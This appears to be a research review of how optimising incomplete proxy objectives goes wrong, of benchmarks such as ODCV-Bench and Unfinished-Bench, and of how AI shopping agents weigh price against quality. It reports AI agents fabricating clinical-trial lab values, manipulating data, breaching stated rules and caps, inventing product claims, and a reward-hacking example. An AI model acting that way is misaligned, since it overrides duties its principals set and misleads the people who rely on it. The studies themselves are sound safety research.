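Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement.

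Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7, 7, with a total value of 16. As it shifts attention evenly towards the rewarded pair, the total rises to 20 at 5, 5, 5, 5, then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The designers would have done better to keep the original ranking, although the early results were an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall for every pair of attributes the designers could reward.

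### Protecting the other aims or updating the objective

One remedy is to base the reward on the full state of the world and require the agent to leave every unmentioned attribute as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. If the company's effort starts at 1, 7, 4, an agent that must keep sustainability at 4 moves to 4, 4, 4 and raises the value from 5.65 to 6. But if the effort starts at 1, 10, 1, the agent can reach only 5.5, 5.5, 1, worth 5.69, because it cannot correct the shortage of sustainability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is also hard to build an agent that avoids affecting a large set of things nobody has listed.

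The other remedy is for the person to keep updating the proxy. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the agent might ruin an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain, before the person can react. The only safe instruction would then be to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces omitted attributes only as much as it needs to in order to improve the included ones.

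With such an agent, the person can choose attributes by their sensitivity, the extra utility from spending slightly more of the shared resource on them. The person puts the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, lets the agent work for a short time and then chooses again. Each round improves the outcome as long as the agent changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and the person can still change the objective.

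Given diminishing returns, combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome. In each round, the person puts only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the agent keeps the others fixed. When effort is split 1, 3, 8 across cost, quality and sustainability, extra effort adds the most value on cost and the least on sustainability, so the agent evens those two out to give 4.5, 3, 4.5. Quality is now the most sensitive. Trading it against cost gives 3.75, 3.75, 4.5, and further rounds approach 4, 4, 4. The value rises from 5.56 to 5.97 in the first round and to 5.99 in the second. The person never has to write down a complete objective, but must know in each round which aim most needs more effort.

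### Objectives that mention every aim

The theorem covers proxies that leave an attribute out completely. Neth argued that a simplified objective might include every attribute and still trade them off wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and call such an objective a tradeoff proxy.

Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. Its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. Cheaper ingredients let it serve more meals but reduce satisfaction. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the range of possible outcomes is bounded, every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some proxy that increases with every attribute. An agent optimising one such proxy would therefore serve as many meals as possible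 and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

For example, if the purchasing agent's score is 0.8 × cost + 0.1 × quality + 0.1 × sustainability, applied directly to units of effort, the agent puts all 12 units into cost. The value is then √12, or 3.46, which is lower than if it had ignored only sustainability. An error in the weights alone does less damage. If the score correctly uses square roots but gives sustainability half its proper weight, the agent spends 1.33 units on it and the value is 5.77. At a tenth of the proper weight, the agent spends only 0.06 units on it and the value is 5.13.

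Cross and colleagues also examine whether tests before release could catch a bad objective. They imagine a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An agent might value three settings exactly as people do but rate the collision highest, so that it agrees with people 75% of the time and still causes a crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and a single disagreement could still be fatal. If the world varies continuously, an objective can pass any test that allows even a small rate of error and still be highest in the worst possible state. They prove this by adding a very thin spike at that state to an otherwise accurate objective.

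Cross and colleagues admit that these objectives are contrived. They show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst outcome only if the range of possible outcomes has an unusual shape. The restaurant result is harder to dismiss, because misjudging the exchange rate between two aims is an ordinary mistake.

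Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem through the amount of information a designer would have to supply. They study objectives that score outcomes, whatever actions led to them. They compare a very capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal with one that acts at random. A robot that moves at random falls over and does no harm, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to suit it. In this model, disaster comes from competence. Their main theorem is that a safe objective requires

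information about the designer's preferences ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value expected from pursuing an arbitrary goal. Dividing by p matters because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer must describe roughly 1/p alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

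The theorem assumes that the agent can learn nothing about how good one outcome is from how good another is. People's preferences are clearly not like that, since someone who dislikes one power cut will dislike the next. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Even then, the requirement can still be enormous. Both versions concern an agent that optimises a fixed objective. Developers usually train a model for a limited time and then freeze it, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model behaves like the agent in their theorem.

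### Language-model agents under a performance target

Experiments show how far this theory applies to language models. An agent may neglect an aim that nobody stated or breach a duty that it has read. The same theorems apply to both failures, because in each case the objective omits something. But adding the missing aim to the instructions can fix only the first.

The experiment that most closely matches the theory used a reward that left out accuracy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, 20 simulated people chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. The audience saw only the messages and could not check a pitch against the product description, so the reward did not penalise invented details. After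 one type of training, a pitch for a watch case described "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone.

The trained models usually won more often and misled more often. After training, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time, and misrepresentation rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

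El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, so the models broke an explicit instruction when they made false claims. The increase in populist rhetoric is closer to neglecting an unstated aim, because a post can be both truthful and populist. The effects were uneven. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. With a second simulated audience, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

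*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents without any further training in 40 scenarios, known together as ODCV-Bench. Each gives an agent a performance target and instructions to respect ethical, legal or safety limits. In one scenario, an agent must recruit 50 patients a day for a clinical trial without inviting anyone who fails the medical criteria, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. The model Minimax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that these were data entry errors and overwrote all 25 results with made-up numbers between 5.1 and 7.5.

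The current version of the benchmark covers 12 models, including several from 2026. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and it was at least 25% for nine of the models. One version of each scenario told the agent to make sure it reached the target, and the other only made the target attractive. The direct order led to more violations overall, but many occurred without it. Of the 473 pairs of runs, 109 had violations in both versions, 50 only under the direct order and 30 only under the softer incentive.

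The agents breached stated duties, and few of these breaches came from ignorance. When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, the models rated 247 of the 298 violations as unethical. Behaviour also varied widely with context, as agents manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5% when preparing a similar grant application. The benchmark is a stress test with deliberate loopholes and other language models as judges, so its rates don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which tests agents against rules drawn from regulations, also found that strong task performance under pressure often came with a sharp fall in compliance.

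A target can also lead agents to break a rule that they would refuse to break on request. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models 828 economic decisions, such as setting wages or managing investments. In some, a cap limited how much of a risky asset a fund could hold. When a user openly asked the agent to exceed the cap, none of the models did. When the agent instead had a target for returns, two models broke the cap in 92% and 94% of their actions, and two others did so in more than 30%.

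That contrast was unusually sharp. Across all cases, six of the eight models committed more violations when a user asked for them. But even when the models were given only a performance objective, between 10.1% and 29.5% of actions broke a rule. These violations are closer to the theory than those in ODCV-Bench, because the target for returns leaves out the cap. They are still not pure cases of an unstated aim, since minimum wages and limits on fund holdings are well-known rules.

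The clearest evidence on how the placement of a rule affects agents comes from *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 97 office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as a requirement for two signatures on a payment, and nobody was available to grant an exception. In one version, the user stated the rule in the request. In another, it appeared only in an internal document that the agent had to consult.

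Across 12 open models, agents broke the rule in 4.7% of tasks when the user had stated it, and in 32.2% when it was in the document. The rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to finish the task and software sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early. In 98.3% of the violations of the document's rule under this pressure, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning 87 times. So even when agents know about a duty, many give it much less weight if the user's request leaves it out.

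Agents sometimes neglect stated aims even when they have no incentive to break a rule. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on simple balancing tasks over many steps, such as harvesting a renewable resource without exhausting it, or pursuing several aims with diminishing returns. The feedback reported every aim separately. The models often did well for many steps and clearly understood the aims, but then drifted into maximising just one. The objective already included every aim, so a more complete objective would not have solved the problem.

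None of these experiments isolates an aim that the agent could not have known about. Shopping experiments, in which the user states no priorities, come closer.

### How far mild optimisation is safe

Many people who work with imperfect measures would find this argument too pessimistic. They would say that mild optimisation of a good proxy is usually harmless. Companies reward sales and schools reward test results, often with good effects, and a sensible manager does not push any measure to its limit.

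The effort example partly supports this. Small errors near the best split reduce the value very little: moving one unit from sustainability to the other two aims, from 4, 4, 4 to 4.5, 4.5, 3, lowers it from 6 to 5.97. Starting from 2, 2, 8, an agent that ignores sustainability benefits the company until it has moved 4 units to the other two aims.

Marklund and colleagues also support part of the view, noting that most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed objective have been benign and that designers can usually fix a particular flaw once they find it. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law, about an agent that balances pursuing its proxy against staying close to a harmless default way of acting. A number λ sets how hard the agent pushes for the proxy. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some positive λ give a better result than the default, even if the designer can communicate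 very little about what matters. Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by keeping a model close to its earlier version or by stopping training early. Cross and colleagues favour another method, the quantilizer, which picks from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one.

It is hard to know when to stop optimising. Goldilocks' law establishes that a good level of pressure exists, but not how to find it. The proxy can't be used to find it either, because the agent's score in the effort table rises as smoothly after the best split as before it. To notice the turning point, someone has to check sustainability at least now and then, but an aim is often missing from the objective because it is hard to observe.

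The loss also depends on the starting point. A company that spends 4 units on sustainability can tolerate losing one, but a company that spends only 1 unit loses 0.79 by moving it. Competitive businesses may already have cut spending on unmeasured aims close to the minimum before they start using an agent.

The experiments give the optimistic view mixed support. El and Zou found that modest training produced modest harm, and most messages still had none of the problems they checked for. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in ODCV-Bench. In *Unfinished-Bench*, where models got an ordinary request to complete a task with no added pressure, half of them broke documented rules in at most 6.2% of tasks, but the other half did so in 50% to 66%.

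Ling and colleagues ran agents for 30 periods with steadily rising targets, and some that followed the rules at first later began to break them. Newer models do not reliably break fewer rules. When Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors, the violation rate fell in five cases and rose in four. Only two of these changes clearly exceeded chance, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT.

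The optimistic view also assumes that harm grows gradually, as it does in the effort table. That is reasonable for scenery or delivery times, where a slightly worse result does only slightly more harm, but not for falsified medical records, where a single false result could put an ineligible patient into a trial. Li and colleagues conclude that agents should treat ethical and legal requirements as limits on the strategies they may consider, rather than as penalties to weigh against the target.

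Even a rough limit of this kind prevents the unlimited loss, and nobody has to work out the correct weight. If the company requires at least 3 units of effort on sustainability, an agent that otherwise ignores it chooses 4.5, 4.5 and 3. The value is 5.97 with square roots and 4.11 with logarithms, close to the best possible 6 and 4.16.

But the agent has to obey the limit, and Lee and colleagues found that many agents read a rule, wrote it down and then broke it. It is safer to block violations where possible, as payment software does when it rejects a purchase over the user's budget. In the clinical trial scenario, the agent could alter the laboratory results only because it had permission to write to the patients' files.

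## How AI agents trade off price, quality and other aims in tests

A user who says only "book me a room" hasn't said how much price matters relative to quality, so the agent has to weigh them itself. Researchers can estimate how it does this by giving it many choices and recording what it picks. Economists have long studied shoppers this way, and several groups have recently done the same with language models.

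### Estimating weights from choices

The usual tool is a logit model. It gives each option a score, which is a weighted sum of its attributes, and assumes that a chooser is more likely to pick an option the further its score is ahead. For two hotel rooms, A and B,

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The researcher then looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. An extra constant in d absorbs any habit of picking whichever option comes first, so that the habit does not distort the other weights.

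*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) fitted this model to hotel bookings by 28 language models. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, one set of bookings gave a weight of 3.45 on each point of the guest review score (out of 10) and −4.12 on the natural logarithm of the price. The logarithm makes equal percentage increases count equally, so an extra $10 matters more for a $100 room than for an $800 one.

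The ratio of the two weights gives the model's willingness to pay, the extra money a chooser would give up for one more unit of an attribute. At a price of $250, one more dollar raises the logarithm by about 1/250, so it lowers the score by 4.12/250, or about 0.0165. A review point raises the score by 3.45. Dividing the second number by the first gives

willingness to pay = 3.45 ÷ 4.12 × $250 ≈ $209 per review point.

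This rate applies to small differences, so a tenth of a point is worth about $21. A whole extra point would offset a price rise of about $328, more than ten times as much, because each added dollar matters less as the price rises.

One of Kireyev's tasks shows how the weights affect a choice. The voco Times Square South has three stars, a review score of 8.0 and a price of $148. The Kimpton Theta has four stars, a score of 8.2 and a price of $281. On price and reviews alone, Gemma's weights put the voco ahead by 2.64 for price and behind by 0.69 for reviews, a net lead of 1.95 that gives it an 88% chance of being chosen. Phi-4 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, has a similar weight on reviews (3.25) but a much smaller one on price (−0.80). For Phi, the voco is ahead by only 0.51 on price and behind by 0.65 on reviews, so the Kimpton is slightly ahead even without counting its extra star.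 Gemma did choose the voco, and Phi chose the Kimpton.

Larger weights mean a model chooses more consistently. If both of Gemma's weights doubled, it would pick the voco 98% of the time instead of 88%, but its willingness to pay would still be $209, because that depends on the ratio of the weights, which shows what the model favours.

### Hotel bookings with no information about the guest

Kireyev asked each model to book a one-night stay in New York, with no information about the traveller. Half of the 3,600 tasks had two options and half had three, drawn from 179 real hotels priced from $45 to $1,650. Each model was given every task with the options in two different orders. The models ranged from small open ones, the oldest from 2023, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 2026, so the newest models of late 2026 are missing.

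Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Across the 20 models with reliable estimates, willingness to pay for a review point ranged from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. Even within one family, it was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three. A travel company that switched to the smallest version to save on computing could therefore book more expensive rooms for its customers.

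More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict whether a model leaned towards price or quality. Knowing which company made a model did not help predict which hotel brands it preferred. Eleven of the 23 models with measurable preferences favoured all five big chains over an otherwise similar independent hotel. GPT-5.4 had the strongest brand preference, and its odds of booking a hotel rose almost ninefold if the hotel belonged to Wyndham. Location explained part of this, but the odds were still about 3.4 times higher after Kireyev allowed for the neighbourhood.

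The other five models, all small and open, had no measurable preferences because they nearly always took the first hotel on the list. Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option between 88% and 100% of the time. A company would be unwise to build a booking agent on such a model, because a booking site could decide almost everything the agent bought by reordering the page. List order also affected other models. Mistral-Nemo 12B took the first option in 81% of cases, while the larger Qwen3 models tended to choose options further down.

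Some models did not count each extra dollar equally. For Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, price made little difference up to about $200 and then counted heavily, so it worked more like a budget limit than a weight. GPT-5.4 Nano slightly preferred rooms priced just above the cheapest tenth to rooms within it, as if a very low price signaled a problem. A hotel in the cheapest tenth could therefore win bookings from Nano by charging a little more.

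The dollar amounts also depend on how the researcher asks. When Kireyev let five models reason in writing before they answered, willingness to pay fell in all five, and Phi-4 Mini's dropped from $1,020 to $147. The ranking of the models changed less. Many real agents reason before they act, so the figures are better evidence of how models differ than of what a particular agent would spend.

### Position, badges and missed bargains

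An agent might learn something from the order of a hotel list, since booking sites often put popular rooms first. Allouah and colleagues removed that possibility by shuffling product positions at random in ACES, their simulated shop. In each test, an agent sees eight products in two rows of four and buys one. The products came from Amazon and covered eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. The researchers also varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They then fitted a logit model to the choices of three AI models from 2025.

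The same ratio of weights shows how much each advantage was worth. For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight on the top row was 1.224 and the weight on the logarithm of price was −1.623. A product that moves up from the bottom row can therefore multiply its price by e^(1.224/1.623), or 2.13, and remain as attractive as before. The table gives the price increase that would cancel out each advantage:

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
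|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Ratings, reviews and shop badges may indicate quality, although here the researchers had assigned the badges at random. A product's place in the top row doesn't benefit the buyer, yet Claude and GPT-4.1 gave it roughly as much weight as a doubling of the price. Within that row, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Claude favoured the middle two.

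Telling the agents to ignore position did little to change its effect on their choices. The effect persisted when they received a plain ranked list of product data, so it did not come from the look of the page. Telling an agent to prioritise price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but some of the position effect remained.

Other tests in ACES involved no trade-off. The eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, so an agent that gave any weight to price should have chosen it. With a 1% discount, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, failed to choose the cheaper product more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 still failed in about 9% of trials when the discount was small. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 72% of trials, Claude Sonnet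 4 in 29% and GPT-4.1 in about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. The agents made fewer errors when the differences were larger. Missing a 1% discount costs a shopper very little, but a seller who makes a small price cut or a small improvement can't rely on these agents to respond to it.

The choice of model also affected which products sold. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, compared with about 25% for the other two models, and some staplers never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted between products. A customer whose agent was updated in this way could start receiving different goods even if the shop and the customer's tastes stayed the same.

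Sellers can exploit these tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. In three-quarters of cases the rewrite made no clear difference, but in a few the gain exceeded 20 points.

### Cleaner flights and local fruit

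Choosing a hotel room or a stapler mostly means weighing the buyer's money against their own comfort. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, included choices that affect other people. They gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 people in the United States and ran each task 100 times on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They collected the main data in August and September 2024, and newer models have since replaced all six.

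One task asked for a return flight from New York to Los Angeles. The cheapest option cost $400 and emitted 450 kg of carbon dioxide. The cleanest emitted 410 kg and cost $20 or $40 more, depending on the version of the task, so choosing it meant paying at least $500 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Twenty-eight percent of the people chose the cleanest flight. Llama 3.1 and Claude chose it about half the time, the two GPT models chose it in at most 17% of runs, and Llama 2 and Gemini never did.

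These percentages mean different things for people and for models. The 28% comes from 100 people who each chose once, and many of them may have firm views. The figure for Claude comes from asking one model the same question 100 times. A user who sent Claude that request would have had a roughly even chance of getting the cleaner flight, whatever their views on the climate.

In another task, the agent had to buy a fruit basket as a gift, either from a farmers' market for $50 or from a supermarket chain for $45. Claude chose the market every time and 76% of the people chose it, but the other five models chose it in 5% of runs or fewer. In a preliminary version, the market charged $55 and the models never chose it, which suggests that Claude's cut-off was somewhere between $50 and $55.

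When the models had to buy batteries, all six always paid $15.00 to a shop that protects customers' data, although a shop that sells the data charged $12.50. Only 70% of the people did the same. The other five models therefore always accepted a 20% premium for privacy, though they usually refused an 11% premium for local fruit. A user who watched one of these agents buy fruit would have learned little about how it would buy batteries.

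All six models differed significantly from the people in 21 of the 30 tasks, and some models differed from one another in 27. The order of the options again had a large effect. When the researchers tried three other orders in two of the tasks, all the models changed their choices substantially, but none of these orders brought them close to the human results.

### Agents that know something about the user

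An agent often knows a little about its user, such as the purpose of a trip or a few past bookings. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They gave models 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel, at prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. Their prompt built on *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which asked models to trade a user's money against waiting, walking, hunger and pain. They report results for three models, GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Llama 3.3 70B (2024) and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026). They compared these results with those of Masiero and colleagues, who studied the same room features with human guests in 2015.

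With no information about the user, the models' willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars was as follows:

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The models valued the view less than people did, and they valued the club and the right to cancel much more. The figures for the view are unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two rooms, Llama's figure fell from HK$511 to HK$193 and GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365. Only Gemini's stayed roughly the same, at HK$241.

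The wording of the prompt also affected how much the models would pay. The prompt described the club's breakfasts and evening cocktails, but said only that the room had a view of the harbour. Cutting the club's description roughly halved what the models would pay for the club. Adding boats and sunsets to the description of the view almost doubled Gemini's figure for it and more than quadrupled the other two models' figures. The comparison with people therefore partly reflects how appealingly the prompt described each feature.

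The researchers then told the models that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Gemini's willingness to pay for the view rose from HK$264 to about HK$17,100. Business travellers in the 2015 study would pay HK$906.

The HK$17,100 figure means that price had almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices. Willingness to pay has the weight on price in its denominator, so it becomes very large as that weight approaches zero. The figure is not a sum that Gemini was ready to spend, since no two rooms in the test differed in price by more than HK$1,600. GPT-4o and Llama reacted less strongly to the same profile, with figures for the view of HK$304 and HK$800.

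Another profile described a student who wanted to travel the world "as budget-friendly as possible". With this profile, Gemini chose the cheapest room every time, however much more comfortable the other rooms were. The other two models chose the cheapest room more than 95% of the time.

These profiles were extreme, and the models could be said to have done as they were told. A student who asks for the most budget-friendly option has arguably asked for the cheapest room. But following instructions doesn't justify what happened when the researchers combined the business profile with three past choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room. Gemini's weight on price then changed sign, so a higher price made it more likely to choose a room. Neither the traveller nor the company gains by paying more for the same room.

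Even without a profile, showing the models three past choices in which the user took the more expensive room raised their willingness to pay for the club 6- to 10-fold. The models seem to have treated these choices mainly as a sign that the user didn't mind spending, though the user might have wanted a better view or a refundable booking.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found a similar pattern in shopping. Their system, ABxLab, alters web pages before the agent sees them. In more than 80,000 trials, agents opened two product pages in a copy of an online shop and put one product in the basket. The study tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

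When the agents had no information about the user, they usually put ratings ahead of price. For GPT-5, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 62 percentage points, and a lower price raised it by about 25. When ratings were equal, a lower price raised it by 76 points. This resembles a lexicographic rule, in which price matters mainly as a tie-breaker. In a follow-up test with wider price gaps, even doubling the price had only a modest effect. The agents seemed to respond more to which product was cheaper than to how much cheaper it was. If so, willingness to pay describes these agents poorly, because it assumes that the amount matters.

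Cherep and colleagues then gave six of the models a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user values highly-rated products." The models based their choices mainly on the stated preference and gave the other attributes much less weight. When told that the user highly valued expert recommendations, they almost always picked the product that had one and mostly disregarded price and rating. The researchers compare these sentences to switches. A person who says they are on a tight budget might still pay a dollar more for something that lasts twice as long.

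A stated preference can also have an effect the user did not intend. When the prompt in one of Kireyev's variations told six models to book for a value-conscious client, all six put more weight on quality relative to price. GPT-5.4 Mini's willingness to pay for a review point rose from $212 to $427, and Gemma 2 9B's rose from $70 to $215. That may suit a client who wants good value for money, but it is the opposite of what a client who meant "cheap" wanted.

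Even when an agent understands a user's preference, it may pursue a poor proxy for it. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes web agents that had to buy headphones for a frugal user. They consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge and described it as the frugal option, although comparable pairs without a badge cost less.

### Comparisons with human choices

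The human figures are a weak standard for judging agents, so not every gap between agents and people should be treated as an error by the agents. The hotel-view study relies on research from 2015 about one medium-sized hotel. ABxLab's human baseline comes from 30 people who made 50 choices each, and ACES has no human baseline. Arunasalam and colleagues recruited 100 people from a single country, who spent imaginary money and could probably tell that some tasks were about ethics.

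Kireyev had no human choices on the same tasks, so he collected estimates from earlier hotel studies. Most put the value of a review point between $0 and about $60 a night, less than the most frugal model's $68. But some of these studies measured how review scores affect the prices hotels charge, which also depend on supply, and others measured how people search through long lists. Kireyev treats the comparison as a check on plausibility and does not claim that it gives a correct value.

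Even if an agent's choices matched people's perfectly on average, it could still serve a particular user badly, because people differ a lot. In one study of tourists that Kireyev cites, a group of 28% hardly responded to price. An agent that books expensive rooms with excellent reviews might be ideal for them.

Arunasalam and colleagues argue that an assistant should find out which kind of user it has rather than copy the overall split in people's choices. If 60% of people would buy the greener product, for example, the assistant should not buy it with a probability of 60%. In the fruit basket example, suppose that 76% of users prefer the farmers' market and 24% the supermarket. An agent that always goes to the market satisfies 76% of users. An agent that picks the market at random 76% of the time matches the human figures but satisfies only about 64% of users (0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24).

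Some of the findings, however, reveal errors without a human benchmark. An agent fails anyone who cares about money if it misses the cheaper of two identical products or prefers a room because it costs more. If an agent changes its choice when two rooms swap places on the page, at least one of its choices is wrong, unless the user is indifferent between the rooms. GPT-5.4 and Phi-4 Mini received identical requests, but their spending differed by an average of $146 a night, so at least one of them must often have booked the wrong room for any one traveller with settled tastes.

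### Whether users endorse the agent's choice

In a more direct test, an agent would choose for a real person, who would then say whether the choice was acceptable. None of the hotel and shopping experiments described so far did this. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which discusses ACES and two related studies, points out that none of them uses a model's choice of product to measure how much the user benefits.

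*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared 40 shoppers with "digital twins", language-model agents set up to imitate them. Each person and each twin completed two shopping sessions with an AI shopping assistant, and the twins' product choices differed from those of the people they imitated. This design compares each agent with its own user rather than with an average across users. But people may be happy with a product they would not have picked themselves, so the differences don't show that the shoppers would have objected to their twins' choices.

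*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gave participants an added reason to care whether AI agents got their preferences right, because their bonus could depend on what the agent chose for them. The 296 participants chose between lotteries, and the agents predicted those choices from either the person's past decisions or their written instructions. Lotteries are much simpler than hotel rooms, though, since they involve only money and risk.

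*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) asked people about their satisfaction after they had chosen an e-book with the help of an AI assistant or an ordinary search page. Across two experiments with 2,012 people, an assistant that actively promoted sponsored books led many more people to select one than placement in search results did. Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for $1, and those who had used the persuasive assistant were not significantly less likely to keep it. Keeping the book is weak evidence of satisfaction, because it shows only that the book was worth more than a dollar to the participant. Participants also made the final choice themselves, which may have made them more inclined to defend it.

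Liking a product also differs from permitting an agent to buy it. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), 15 people made 1,110 judgements about whether a shopping agent could buy an item automatically, had to confirm first, or should not buy it at all. Someone might like the agent's choice of laptop and still want to see it before the agent pays.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* trial, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for employees in the company's San Francisco office. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026) reports that 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*.

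Some employees had agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, and others had agents running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, sellers with Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. The people with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage. Asking users whether they are satisfied can reveal a purchase they dislike, but it won't reveal that a seller who is happy to get $20 for a lamp would have got $23 with another agent.

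## How an agent can learn a person's trade-offs, and when it should ask

An agent that knows nothing about its user uses default weights, and one that knows a little often overreacts to what it knows. Both need preference elicitation, which means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or observing choices. The agent can ask the person to state weights or compare pairs of options, study a record of their past choices, or talk with them.

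### Stated weights and comparisons

If the user states weights, such as "speed 60%, scenery 40%", the agent can apply them without inferring anything. But the same weights can pick a different route if speed or scenery is measured on a different scale, and people often misstate what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

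An agent can instead ask the user to choose between two options and work out the weights from the answers. Let w be the weight on speed. The motorway scores w and the coast road 1 − w, so a traveller who prefers the coast road must have a w below 0.5. The agent might then describe an imaginary road that also takes 95 minutes but has a scenery score of only 5, for a total of 0.5 × (1 − w). If the traveller prefers this road to the motorway, w is below a third. If not, w is between a third and a half. Each answer narrows the range without the traveller having to state a weight.

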